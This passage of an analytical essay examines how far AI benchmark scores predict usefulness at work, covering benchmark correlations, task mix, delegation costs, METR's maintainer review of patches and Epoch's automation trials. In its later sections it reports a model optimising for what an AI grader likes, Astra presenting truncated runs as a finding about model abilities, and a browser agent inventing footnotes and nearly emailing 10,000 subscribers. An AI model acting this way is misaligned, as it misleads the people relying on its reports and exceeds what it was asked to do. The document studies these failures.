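Much of the agreement between benchmarks could arise because newer models are better at most things. To adjust for this, Zhu predicted each model's score from its release date and analysed only how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share before this adjustment and 59.6% after it. The drop of about 15 percentage points is uncertain because there are so few configurations, and its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

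Zhu then ran a structural test and a predictive test, with different results. The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it was stronger than random numbers would produce. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the required 1.57, so only the general factor counted, and adjusting for dates didn't change this. When Zhu forced the method to produce three factors, the four economic benchmarks grouped together, with an average loading of 0.72 on one factor compared with 0.32 for the other eight benchmarks. But no rule supported using three factors, and the three were strongly correlated, so the grouping is only weak evidence of a separate economic factor.

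For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but too consistent to be chance.

The tests disagree mainly because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 configurations, random numbers alone can produce a fairly strong factor, so a real pattern has to be very strong to stand out from chance. A much weaker pattern can still improve predictions. The predictive result also doesn't show a special economic ability, because the three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more, on average, than for the economic ones. And the simple average predicted better than the three factors when the prediction method was based on decision trees, though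 these methods were less accurate overall.

So a model with high academic scores will usually score high on economic benchmarks too. But some of the 77% comes from newer models being better at everything, so a general score would probably be a less reliable guide for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month. And since all twelve tests are benchmarks, their agreement doesn't show that any of them predicts value at work.

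Tests that match an occupation more closely may be better guides to usefulness. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) made cheap tests for particular occupations, using one language model to write the questions and another to judge the answers. Across ten models, these tests predicted GDPval scores for the same occupations better than general benchmarks did. The sample is small, and GDPval is itself a benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the tests predict usefulness at work.

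Wan and colleagues also tried to estimate usefulness more directly, by having a language model play a worker who uses a chatbot and records the time saved at each step. People were making little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where this method predicted large savings. Workers may not yet be using AI for everything it can do, and the simulations suggest that privacy rules and companies' private software limit further savings. But the predicted savings may also be too high, since a model playing a worker may overlook practical problems a real worker would face.

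### A firm's own mix of tasks

Even a benchmark made entirely of real work can mislead a firm that does a different mix of work. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that this is predictable. AI is jagged, meaning that it is good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar, so its average performance depends on how common each kind of task is. A simple way to write the difference is

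failure rate at the firm − failure rate on the benchmark = sum over task types of (firm's share − benchmark's share) × failure rate on that type.

For example, suppose a system fails 5% of the time at summarising documents and 60% of the time at reconciling accounts. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are summaries and 10% are accounts, the system fails 10.5% of them (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). At a firm where 40% of the tasks are summaries and 60% are accounts, it would fail 38% of the time. The same system fails more often at the firm because the mix of tasks is different, even though the benchmark contains no mistakes.

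The difference can also favour the firm. If 95% of its tasks were summaries, the system would fail less than 8% of the time. People who learn what a system is bad at can change the mix by doing the accounts themselves and giving it the summaries.

Real benchmarks have an unusual mix of tasks. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* summarises a study in which Zora Wang and colleagues matched more than 10,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. They matched 8,622 tasks to computer and mathematical occupations and only 676 to management. Yet the United States has about 11 million managers and 5.2 million people in computer and mathematical jobs, and the managers earn more than twice as much in total. A software company may therefore get roughly the performance it would expect from the scores, but a firm that mostly wants help with management has much less evidence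 to go on.

An earlier paper by Gans, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a reason why users may meet more failures than an average suggests. If a bridge has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the dangerous spans, so the span she is on averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Halving every span makes the bridge safer, but she still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Similarly, a better model may fail less often while its failures remain just as unevenly spread.

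A benchmark's average score would represent performance across people's work if its tasks were picked in proportion to how often people do them. But GDPval, for example, has the same number of tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it, so its overall score isn't an average over working hours.

Gans recommends that AI companies publish results by type of task, which would let a firm recalculate the average for its own mix of tasks. A firm can also test systems directly on its own work. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, built an internal benchmark to do this, according to Fortune (2025). Such testing is probably the most useful thing a large buyer can do, though small firms may not have enough examples of their work to get a reliable result.

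### When handing over a task is worth it

A failure rate of 38% sounds bad, but whether it makes a system useless depends on costs. The account manager's sum from the beginning also works in money, with the running cost added. Trying the AI first pays when

success rate × value of the human work > running cost + checking cost.

The Remote Labor Index has most of the numbers for this sum. Its average project cost $633, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects. Multiplying these gives about $100, so a client who tried Fable first on every project would save money if running and checking it cost less than $100 a project. (Scale Labs gives a total value of $143,991 for the 240 projects, which is $600 each and would lower the limit to $95.)

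Fable's spending cap was $150 a project, which is more than $100, but the Center for AI Safety doesn't report its average spending, so we can't tell whether delegating to it would lose money. It would if Fable typically spent $120 a project, but not if it typically spent $40.

The $100 limit also assumes that Fable is as likely to succeed on an expensive project as on a cheap one. At launch, the six projects that Manus completed were worth an average of only $287. If Fable's successes were worth the same on average, the limit would be about $45. A client with a project worth the median of $200 could spend only $32.

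Checking seems cheap by comparison. Evaluators at launch spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, which would cost about $4 at the $22 an hour that the average project paid. But they could compare the AI's work with a professional's version. A client without one would need longer and might miss a serious fault. If a client missed one in 20 of Fable's failed projects, and each of those cost $500 to put right, that would add another $21 a project on average (0.842 × 0.05 × $500).

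By the same calculation, a system with a very low score can be close to worthwhile. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720, or about $7 for each of the 240 projects. Agents at launch cost an average of $2.34 a project. If Manus cost about the same and checking cost $4 a project, a client would have come out slightly ahead even with a success rate of 2.5%. But the gain is too small to matter, and a little more checking would eliminate it.

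Clients can do much better by choosing what to delegate. If an AI succeeds half the time at one kind of $200 project, the limit for those projects is $100, even if it fails at nearly everything else. Gans's earlier paper similarly argues that a user who knows which tasks a system does reliably can profit from it even when using it for everything would be a mistake. Learning this takes time, though, and a new model may be unreliable at different tasks.

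How much failures matter also depends on the task. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that a system's best performance matters more than its worst when one success is enough and results are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, so a system that usually fails can still be very valuable. A much higher success rate may still not be enough for a task that has to go right every time and is hard to check.

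### The argument over GPQA

Costs and task mixes explain some of the gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness. They probably don't fully explain why the economy had changed so little by the time models could answer half of GPQA's questions, which surprised Adamczewski. He gives GDPval as another example, because OpenAI presented it as something like an early sign of automation. Burnham replies that the benchmark's name, a pun on GDP, encouraged people to expect too much.

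They also disagree about an older benchmark, Winograd schemas. It tests whether the reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Researchers once considered success on the test a good sign of general intelligence, because answering requires some knowledge of the world. Then language models solved it, and daily life changed little. Adamczewski thinks that if AI had stopped improving at that point, its impact would have been small. Burnham thinks the result marked an important change, because people could now talk to a computer in ordinary language. He argues that even if progress had stopped at the level of GPT-4, firms would have spent years finding uses for it, and it would have been one of the major technologies of the decade.

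The disagreement is largely about delay. If it takes years to put an ability to use, a small economic effect when models first score high on a benchmark is no evidence that the benchmark measures nothing useful. Burnham is right that such delays happen with new technologies. But a defender of any benchmark can always say that the effects are still to come. Tracking what firms gain from one model over several years would help to settle the disagreement. In practice, firms switch to newer models, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of learning to use AI from the benefits of better AI.

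Delay also can't explain why a system with excellent scores makes elementary mistakes for someone who is already using it.

### Training aimed at tests

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation for such mistakes. AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Companies want good scores when they release a model, so they take ideas for these tasks from the benchmarks. If models are also poor at applying what they learn to different tasks, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

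Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because she did well with much less practice.

As with the ARC puzzles, companies can do this without leaked answers by training on many similar tasks. Keeping the questions secret therefore gives only limited protection when the kind of task is public.

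Burnham also suspects that companies train on many more tasks than outsiders see, but he is more optimistic about the result. Coding agents have become useful for work that doesn't look much like the public benchmarks, perhaps because the hidden training covers it. If companies train on enough kinds of real work, scores and usefulness will rise together, even if models remain bad at adapting to anything new. People whose work resembles the training tasks will then find AI very useful, while others won't understand the excitement.

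Researchers could look for a general ability by testing whether a model can play a newly released video game well. Adamczewski doubts that this would reveal much about how the model would do at, say, temporary office work. Burnham therefore suggests keeping benchmarks of both kinds hidden and checking whether models improve on both at once. If they did, they would probably be gaining a general ability, though he admits that a company might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of the hidden tests. The correlations Zhu found can't provide the same evidence, because companies know about all twelve benchmarks and may be training for each separately.

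### Patches that pass the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) directly measures how much a benchmark overstates usefulness for one kind of work, writing software patches. SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, decides whether to accept a patch. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

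To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as the best attainable result and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

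Some patches were rejected only because their code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't properly fix the problem. The reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only in code quality, where the older model had failed the tests. This progress doesn't show up in the acceptance rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

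The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the models. A person who submits a patch usually gets comments and a chance to revise it, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have inflated the 68% and made the models look worse. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because a real project would normally ask for tests.

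The maintainers' decisions also count a patch that needs two minutes of tidying as a failure, although it is worth much more than nothing. To account for this, METR asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. Even when it counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as on the automatic tests, so the maintainers' strictness doesn't explain the whole gap.

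OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, described above, found the opposite fault: some tests reject correct solutions. By contrast, METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. These findings are compatible because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The benchmark can therefore understate how many bugs the best systems can fix while overstating how much of their code a project could use.

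What matters for the future is whether the gap closes as scores rise. The blog post Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* suggests that models pay a "messiness tax" in real work, which may be a fixed fraction of the length of task they can handle. A fixed tax would cause a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / fraction that remains).

If models could handle real tasks only a quarter as long as benchmark tasks, and that length doubled every six months, as the post assumes, real performance would be a year behind the benchmark. New models would keep disappointing people, but their usefulness would grow as fast as their scores.

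In METR's data, the models' adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. This could happen even if maintainers accepted a constant share of the patches that passed. If they always accepted half, for example, a 20-point rise in the test score would raise acceptance by only 10 points. The difference in trends is also uncertain. It isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and it fell to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so repeating the study with 2026 models would give much better evidence on whether the gap is closing.

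## Why success at self-contained tasks is not automation of a job

Even if maintainers accepted every patch an AI wrote, someone would still have to decide which bugs mattered most and how the program should behave, and deal with customers if a fix went wrong. A benchmark of patches doesn't measure this work, however strict the grading.

*Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, made a simple version of this argument when GDPval came out. Mollick's job as a professor includes teaching, research, supporting students and filling out annual reports, so an AI that does one of these things changes how he spends his time but doesn't replace him. Even testing AI on every one of these tasks wouldn't be enough to show that it could replace him, because a task changes when someone makes it self-contained.

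### What a self-contained task leaves out

A worker usually has to find out what somebody wants and gather information before she can do a task. She gets feedback and has to follow her firm's policies while she works, and she is responsible for the result. A self-contained task removes most of this. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give the system one fixed prompt per task, whereas people often go back and forth to work out goals and requirements. The tasks also come without a company's general policies, processes or strategy.

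In GDPval's insurance-claim task, a supervisor at an investigation firm compiles a report from two investigators' reports and some images. In an office, the same work might begin with an email from the insurer: "Anything yet on the Harris claim? Our lawyers are asking." The table shows what the supervisor would have to add. The details of the office version are invented.

| | In the benchmark | In the office |
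|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is wanted | The prompt asks for a PDF report | She phones the insurer and learns that the lawyers want a timeline for a court hearing |
| Gathering context | The reports and images come with the prompt | One report is in the case system, but the other investigator hasn't written his yet and the photos are on his phone |
| Getting feedback | There is one attempt | The investigators disagree about a time, so she asks them both, and the insurer then wants changes to her draft |
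| Following policies | The prompt states any rules that matter | The firm blurs bystanders' faces and never gives an opinion on whether a claimant is lying |
| Taking responsibility | A grader compares two reports | She signs the report and may have to defend it in court |

Somebody has already done most of the work in the first two rows before the benchmark version starts. Writing the report is real work, and GDPval is a reasonable test of it. But even a win-or-tie rate of 90% wouldn't show how often an AI would have noticed that the second report was missing.

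Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports signs of the same problem in GDPval's results. Models did well when they were given a brief, a dataset and clear requirements. They seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships over time, or on reading between the lines to understand what a client wants. This evidence is only suggestive, because those occupations may also have had harder files or stricter graders.

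Unlike the other four, responsibility isn't a skill that a better model could have. If the report contains a false accusation, the claimant can sue the firm and the firm can discipline the supervisor, so she has a reason to read the report before signing it, even if the AI is usually right. An AI company could take over some of this risk by promising to pay for its system's mistakes. Until somebody does, people will still need to do some of the checking, even where the AI works well.

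### How programmers' work changed

Brand and Burnham compare the three benchmarks of paid work with SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow slice of a programmer's job. As AI got better at that slice, coding agents took over writing much of the code, and programmers now spend more time deciding what to build, instructing agents and checking the results. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI saturates the other benchmarks, daily work in those professions will similarly change a great deal, but the scores wouldn't show that those workers were no longer needed.

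The comparison is useful because AI is already very good at the benchmark for this occupation, but generalizing from it to other occupations may be too optimistic. A programmer can check a program by running it and its tests, while a lawyer has to read a contract that an AI wrote, and delegating saves less time when checking takes longer.

The advantage of combining people and AI may be temporary. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects the combination to do better than either alone for a while, but he told Semafor that "as with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone" (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Chess is a favourable example for his argument, because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a chess program doesn't have to work out what a client wants.

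### Small errors and checking time

Full automation requires the AI to get through the whole job with nobody there to catch its mistakes. If a job has a number of steps that each depend on the one before, and the AI is equally reliable at every step, then

chance of finishing correctly = (reliability per step)^(number of steps).

If a job has 20 steps, an AI that is 97% reliable at each one finishes the job correctly 54% of the time. At 99%, it finishes correctly 82% of the time. Going from 97% to 99% would look like a small gain on a benchmark of single steps, but it cuts the share of failed jobs from 46% to 18%. To finish 95% of jobs correctly, the AI would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step.

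This formula can be too pessimistic. It assumes that the AI never fixes a mistake, but an AI that is 97% reliable and fixes two out of three of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99% reliable. The formula also treats mistakes as independent. If they are concentrated in a few unusual jobs, more of the other jobs will come out right. And a long job doesn't necessarily have many steps at which an AI might fail. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects weren't harder for AI than shorter ones.

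Assistance needs a different calculation. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the hours in a job, and checking its work takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand. In a 40-hour week, the AI takes over 24 hours of work. The person spends 6 hours checking it and 16 hours on everything else. She now needs 22 hours for what used to take 40, so her output per hour is about 1.8 times what it was. In general,

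new output per hour ÷ old output per hour = 1 / (1 − share + share × checking cost),

where the share is the part of the hours that AI takes over, and the checking cost is the time spent checking as a fraction of those hours. With a share of 0.6 and a checking cost of 0.25, this is 1 / 0.55.

Even if checking took no time, she would be only 2.5 times as productive, because she would still have the other 16 hours of work to do. If AI did all her work but still needed the same amount of checking, she would be four times as productive and the firm would still need her. A system can therefore be extremely useful without coming close to fully automating a job.

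These figures leave out the work that the AI gets wrong. If she had to redo a fifth of the AI's work by hand, the gain would fall from 1.8 times to 1.5 times. A worker may also think she has saved time when a colleague has to fix the AI's mistakes instead. Jones reports a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory, in which 40% said they had received poor AI-generated work in the past month.

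However, a job that still needs a person may need fewer people. At 1.8 times the output per hour, about 55 workers can do what 100 did before. Whether the other 45 keep their jobs depends on whether the firm has more work for them, which benchmark scores don't measure.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do three tasks based mostly on his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted an attempt as a success only if he would use the result.

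One task was to rebuild the website for an economic model that Epoch had published, which has more than 40 adjustable parameters. Ho gave Claude Code the paper and the original website. It quickly made a working site, but many of the predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and users couldn't compare two sets of parameters.

Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a survey of AI forecasters, using data he supplied. The draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho then gave Claude about 40 comments over two rounds, as an editor might. Claude fixed some of the problems but created new ones, and Ho decided he would rather start again. Benchmarks usually leave out such feedback, but here it wasn't enough to fix the article.

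The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This is dull work that takes Ho about two hours. Claude couldn't reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

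Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task by the end of 2026. He expected the chance to reach 50% by about late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for the publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. He could draw on measured trends for programming and computer use, but his forecast for writing was mostly intuition. He expects AI to improve more slowly at writing because writing is hard to measure and less profitable. By his figures, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000 and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, which makes total pay in software roughly nine times as large.

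Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because other parts of the job will become the difficult ones. Epoch's staff, for example, prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at writing them, the quality of an episode would depend more on asking good follow-up questions. People often don't notice such a bottleneck until they reach it, so Ho thinks those who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do it will tend to predict automation too early.

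This is plausible, but it doesn't show that jobs are safe forever, and Ho himself expects AI to take over his whole job eventually. People who defend human work can always name another bottleneck. The question is whether employers will pay people as much for the work that remains.

### Epoch's larger test

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026, under the name Epoch Automation Reports. It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

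Epoch's test restores much of the context that GDPval removes, including some of an organisation's own standards. But unlike a new employee, the models couldn't ask a colleague what a request meant, a limitation the test shares with the benchmarks it was supposed to improve on.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work against rubrics that listed what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Even these two models would apparently have scored zero under APEX-Agents' all-or-nothing scoring.

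Neither 65% nor zero measures how much work would be left for a person. As Hong and colleagues point out, the models may have met the easier items and missed the harder ones. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble designing experiments that someone could carry out. "Rejected or revised" also covers both drafts that need a quick edit and drafts that a person would have to rewrite.

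In one of the research tasks, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. This conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the analysis had been perfect. Mistakes like this make dependent steps risky, because nothing later in the work forces anyone to notice them.

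Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it made a chart so crowded that readers would struggle to understand it. Epoch's designer made a simple one. Proprietary models generally did best at programming and data analysis, where the task was clear, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clear tasks.

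Epoch had already found that AI could do one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Epoch also removed the task from the evaluation, which makes the result look worse for AI, much as leaving out content writing did on the Remote Labor Index.

In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so the conclusion isn't just a result of testing old systems. It doesn't show that progress has stopped, though, because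 a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% and still fall short of the standard.

thezvi's complaint about the new Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, fits Epoch's results well. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user intended. This is a blogger's judgment and not a measurement, but if he is right, Astra is weakest at working out what the user wants, which is unnecessary on most benchmarks because the task is already specified.

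### How far to trust an organisation's view of its own work

Epoch's staff know what they need from a chart or a research plan better than an outside grader would. But they are judging their own possible replacements, which might make them grade harshly. They also work for an organisation that studies AI, which might be tempted to find that AI can do more than people think. It is hard to say which way these interests affect the scores, if at all.

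A more serious difficulty is that employees' work often needs revising too. Ho says he usually gets a lot of comments on his own drafts. If Epoch's staff did the same 11 tasks in one attempt without help, they might not score 100% either. METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their projects had already accepted. Epoch could check this by having graders mark work from both staff and AI without knowing which is which.

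The evidence is also limited to 11 tasks from one small research organisation. Mantell and Stewart quote the researchers' conclusion that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". Ho recommends that lawyers, economists and others try the same thing with their own jobs, because his results are weak evidence about theirs.

A reporter at the technology newsletter Platformer did this too, with a better result than Ho's. *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes an AI agent that took assignments from an editor and wrote the section that the reporter usually writes. It went "pretty well", although the reporter still has the job. The editor still chose the assignments, so for the newsletter as a whole this was assistance rather than automation, even if the agent did most of one person's usual writing.

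### Why the missing parts may not protect jobs

None of this rules out AI doing the parts of a job that self-contained tasks leave out. There are reasons to think it is learning to do some of them, and that firms can get rid of others.

The argument from small errors looks weaker after MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch developed with METR. The AI gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not look inside, and must write a new program that behaves identically. It can test both programs on any input, any number of times, and compare their outputs.

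On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski described early experiments in which the best systems rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, into web pages. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, though he called the guess extremely speculative. The systems made substantial progress on programs of about 100,000 lines but hadn't finished them within a billion tokens.

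A job this size has far more than 20 steps. If every mistake were permanent, even an AI that got each step right 99.9% of the time would almost never complete a few thousand steps correctly. The systems succeeded because they could find their mistakes by comparing their program's output with the original's, and then fix them. Long projects are therefore possible when feedback is exact and immediate. But MirrorCode doesn't test whether an AI can find out what somebody wants, because the AI can settle any question about that by checking the original program, which the people who first wrote it couldn't do.

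Anthropic claims a success with much looser instructions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. For eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which are copies that each do part of the work. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. Fable must have made many design decisions itself. However, operating systems are a familiar kind of program with a lot of public documentation, and nobody had to depend on this one.

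Agents are also getting better at gathering context. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick describes asking Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He couldn't find any public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games for it on the first attempt. Nobody had specified what would be fun on such a limited device, so Fable had to decide that too.

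Office records are often less tidy than code. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether models can find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes, spent on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That is a demanding standard, and the result suggests that the best agents can often find context for themselves. But somebody still has to decide which figures are worth asking about.

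Some benchmarks now also include company rules. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduces a test with 657 tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. Agents work across 40 simulated applications, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases, and get credit only for objectives they complete without breaking the rules. In November, Hindustan Times reported AutomationBench scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, though these may follow a different scoring method. The test covers gathering context and following written policies, but in many offices the important policies are unwritten.

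Firms can also change the work to suit AI. The investigation firm could replace the insurer's vague email with a form that asks what the report is for, who will read it and when they need it. Its investigators could enter times and upload photos while they are still on site. The supervisor would then have much less to find out, even though no AI had learned to do that part of the job. Supermarkets did something similar with self-checkout. They got customers to do the scanning, so they didn't need a machine that could do everything a cashier does.

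thezvi makes a related point about the new Astra, which he thinks is highly useful to people who can set up the work so that it needs no wisdom. This is probably the strongest reason not to rely on the gap between tasks and jobs. If firms can make a job into a series of self-contained tasks, scores on such tasks become a much better guide to automating it. But the redesign takes work and has to be worth the cost. It also suits routine claims better than strange ones, so the firm would still need someone for the exceptions and someone to sign the reports.

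### What a test of a whole job would need

To test full automation, an evaluator would have to give an AI the whole job for months, with requests arriving in the form an employee would receive them. The AI would need to be able to ask people questions and use the firm's systems. The people who normally accept or reject the work would judge it, preferably without knowing who had done it, and the evaluator would compare the results with those of a person doing the same job. The evaluator would also have to record all the time people spent on instructions, checking and repairs beyond what they would spend on an employee, because otherwise assistance could easily be mistaken for full automation.

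The test would be slow if serious mistakes were rare. Suppose a firm wanted to be 95% confident that its AI made a serious mistake in fewer than one report in 100. It would need to see about 300 reports in a row without one, because an AI that failed exactly 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 reports without a serious mistake (0.99^300). At five reports a week, this would take more than a year. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a newer model would replace the one being tested long before the firm had a result.

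A small business is a convenient place to try, because its profits provide a score and it has to deal with real customers. Mollick has started something close to this by telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the governments ask for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, wrote a marketing plan, and set prices.

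This includes several things that benchmarks leave out. Fable had to decide what to sell, find the information and work with limited human help. Customers will provide the feedback, and Mollick is responsible if something goes wrong. However, he published his account when the model came out, so it shows that Fable could set up a business but not that it could run one. Mollick says that most jobs fall outside even his definition of AGI, because using a computer is only one part of them. If the business earns $20,000 and he keeps to his four hours a year, that will be good evidence that AI can do a whole job, though the AI chose the job.

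## What firms' output and economic statistics say about the scores

If benchmark scores kept rising rapidly while the output of the average worker barely changed, that would not necessarily vindicate people who distrust benchmarks or think AI is overrated. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that firms were investing rapidly in computers while measured productivity grew slowly. The computers did raise productivity, but only where firms also reorganised their work and built new skills.

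### Three explanations of the lag

One explanation is that the scores overstate what AI can do at work (the benchmark-reality gap). Another is that AI is about as able as the scores suggest, but firms are slow to adopt it and to reorganise around it. It is also possible that AI speeds up one stage of the work and the gains get held up at later stages. Each explanation predicts something different:

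| Explanation | People who use AI heavily | Later stages of the work | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores overstate ability | Hardly faster, or slower | Many faults and much rework | Gains stay small however long people use AI |
| Adoption is slow | Much more productive, but few in number | No particular delay | Gains grow as use spreads and people learn |
| Gains are held up | Produce much more at their own stage | Queues, and small gains in finished output | Gains grow when somebody clears the bottleneck |

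All three can be partly true, and their effects multiply. In a hypothetical example, 20% of workers use AI for 25% of their hours, and it saves them 30% of that time. The saving across all workers is 1.5% (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3). If only a third of that saving gets through later stages, finished output rises by 0.5%, even though the people using AI are right that it helps them a lot.

### Individual developers

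Software is the best place to compare the explanations, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. The early experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. A randomly chosen group got the tool and completed about 26% more tasks than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

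METR's 2025 trial had the opposite result. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, at a time when scores on coding benchmarks were rising quickly. The first explanation predicts this, and the trial gave pessimists about benchmarks a good argument.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. At the company they studied, AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Open-source projects of the kind in METR's trial are often old and large. METR's later study of patches, described above, suggests another reason. If about half the patches that pass the tests aren't good enough to accept, a developer with high standards has to repair a lot of the AI's code.

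The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools from early 2025. METR has measured far longer time horizons for newer models. Longer horizons don't prove that the slowdown has gone, but the trial's result may not hold for newer tools.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before someone merges them into the program.

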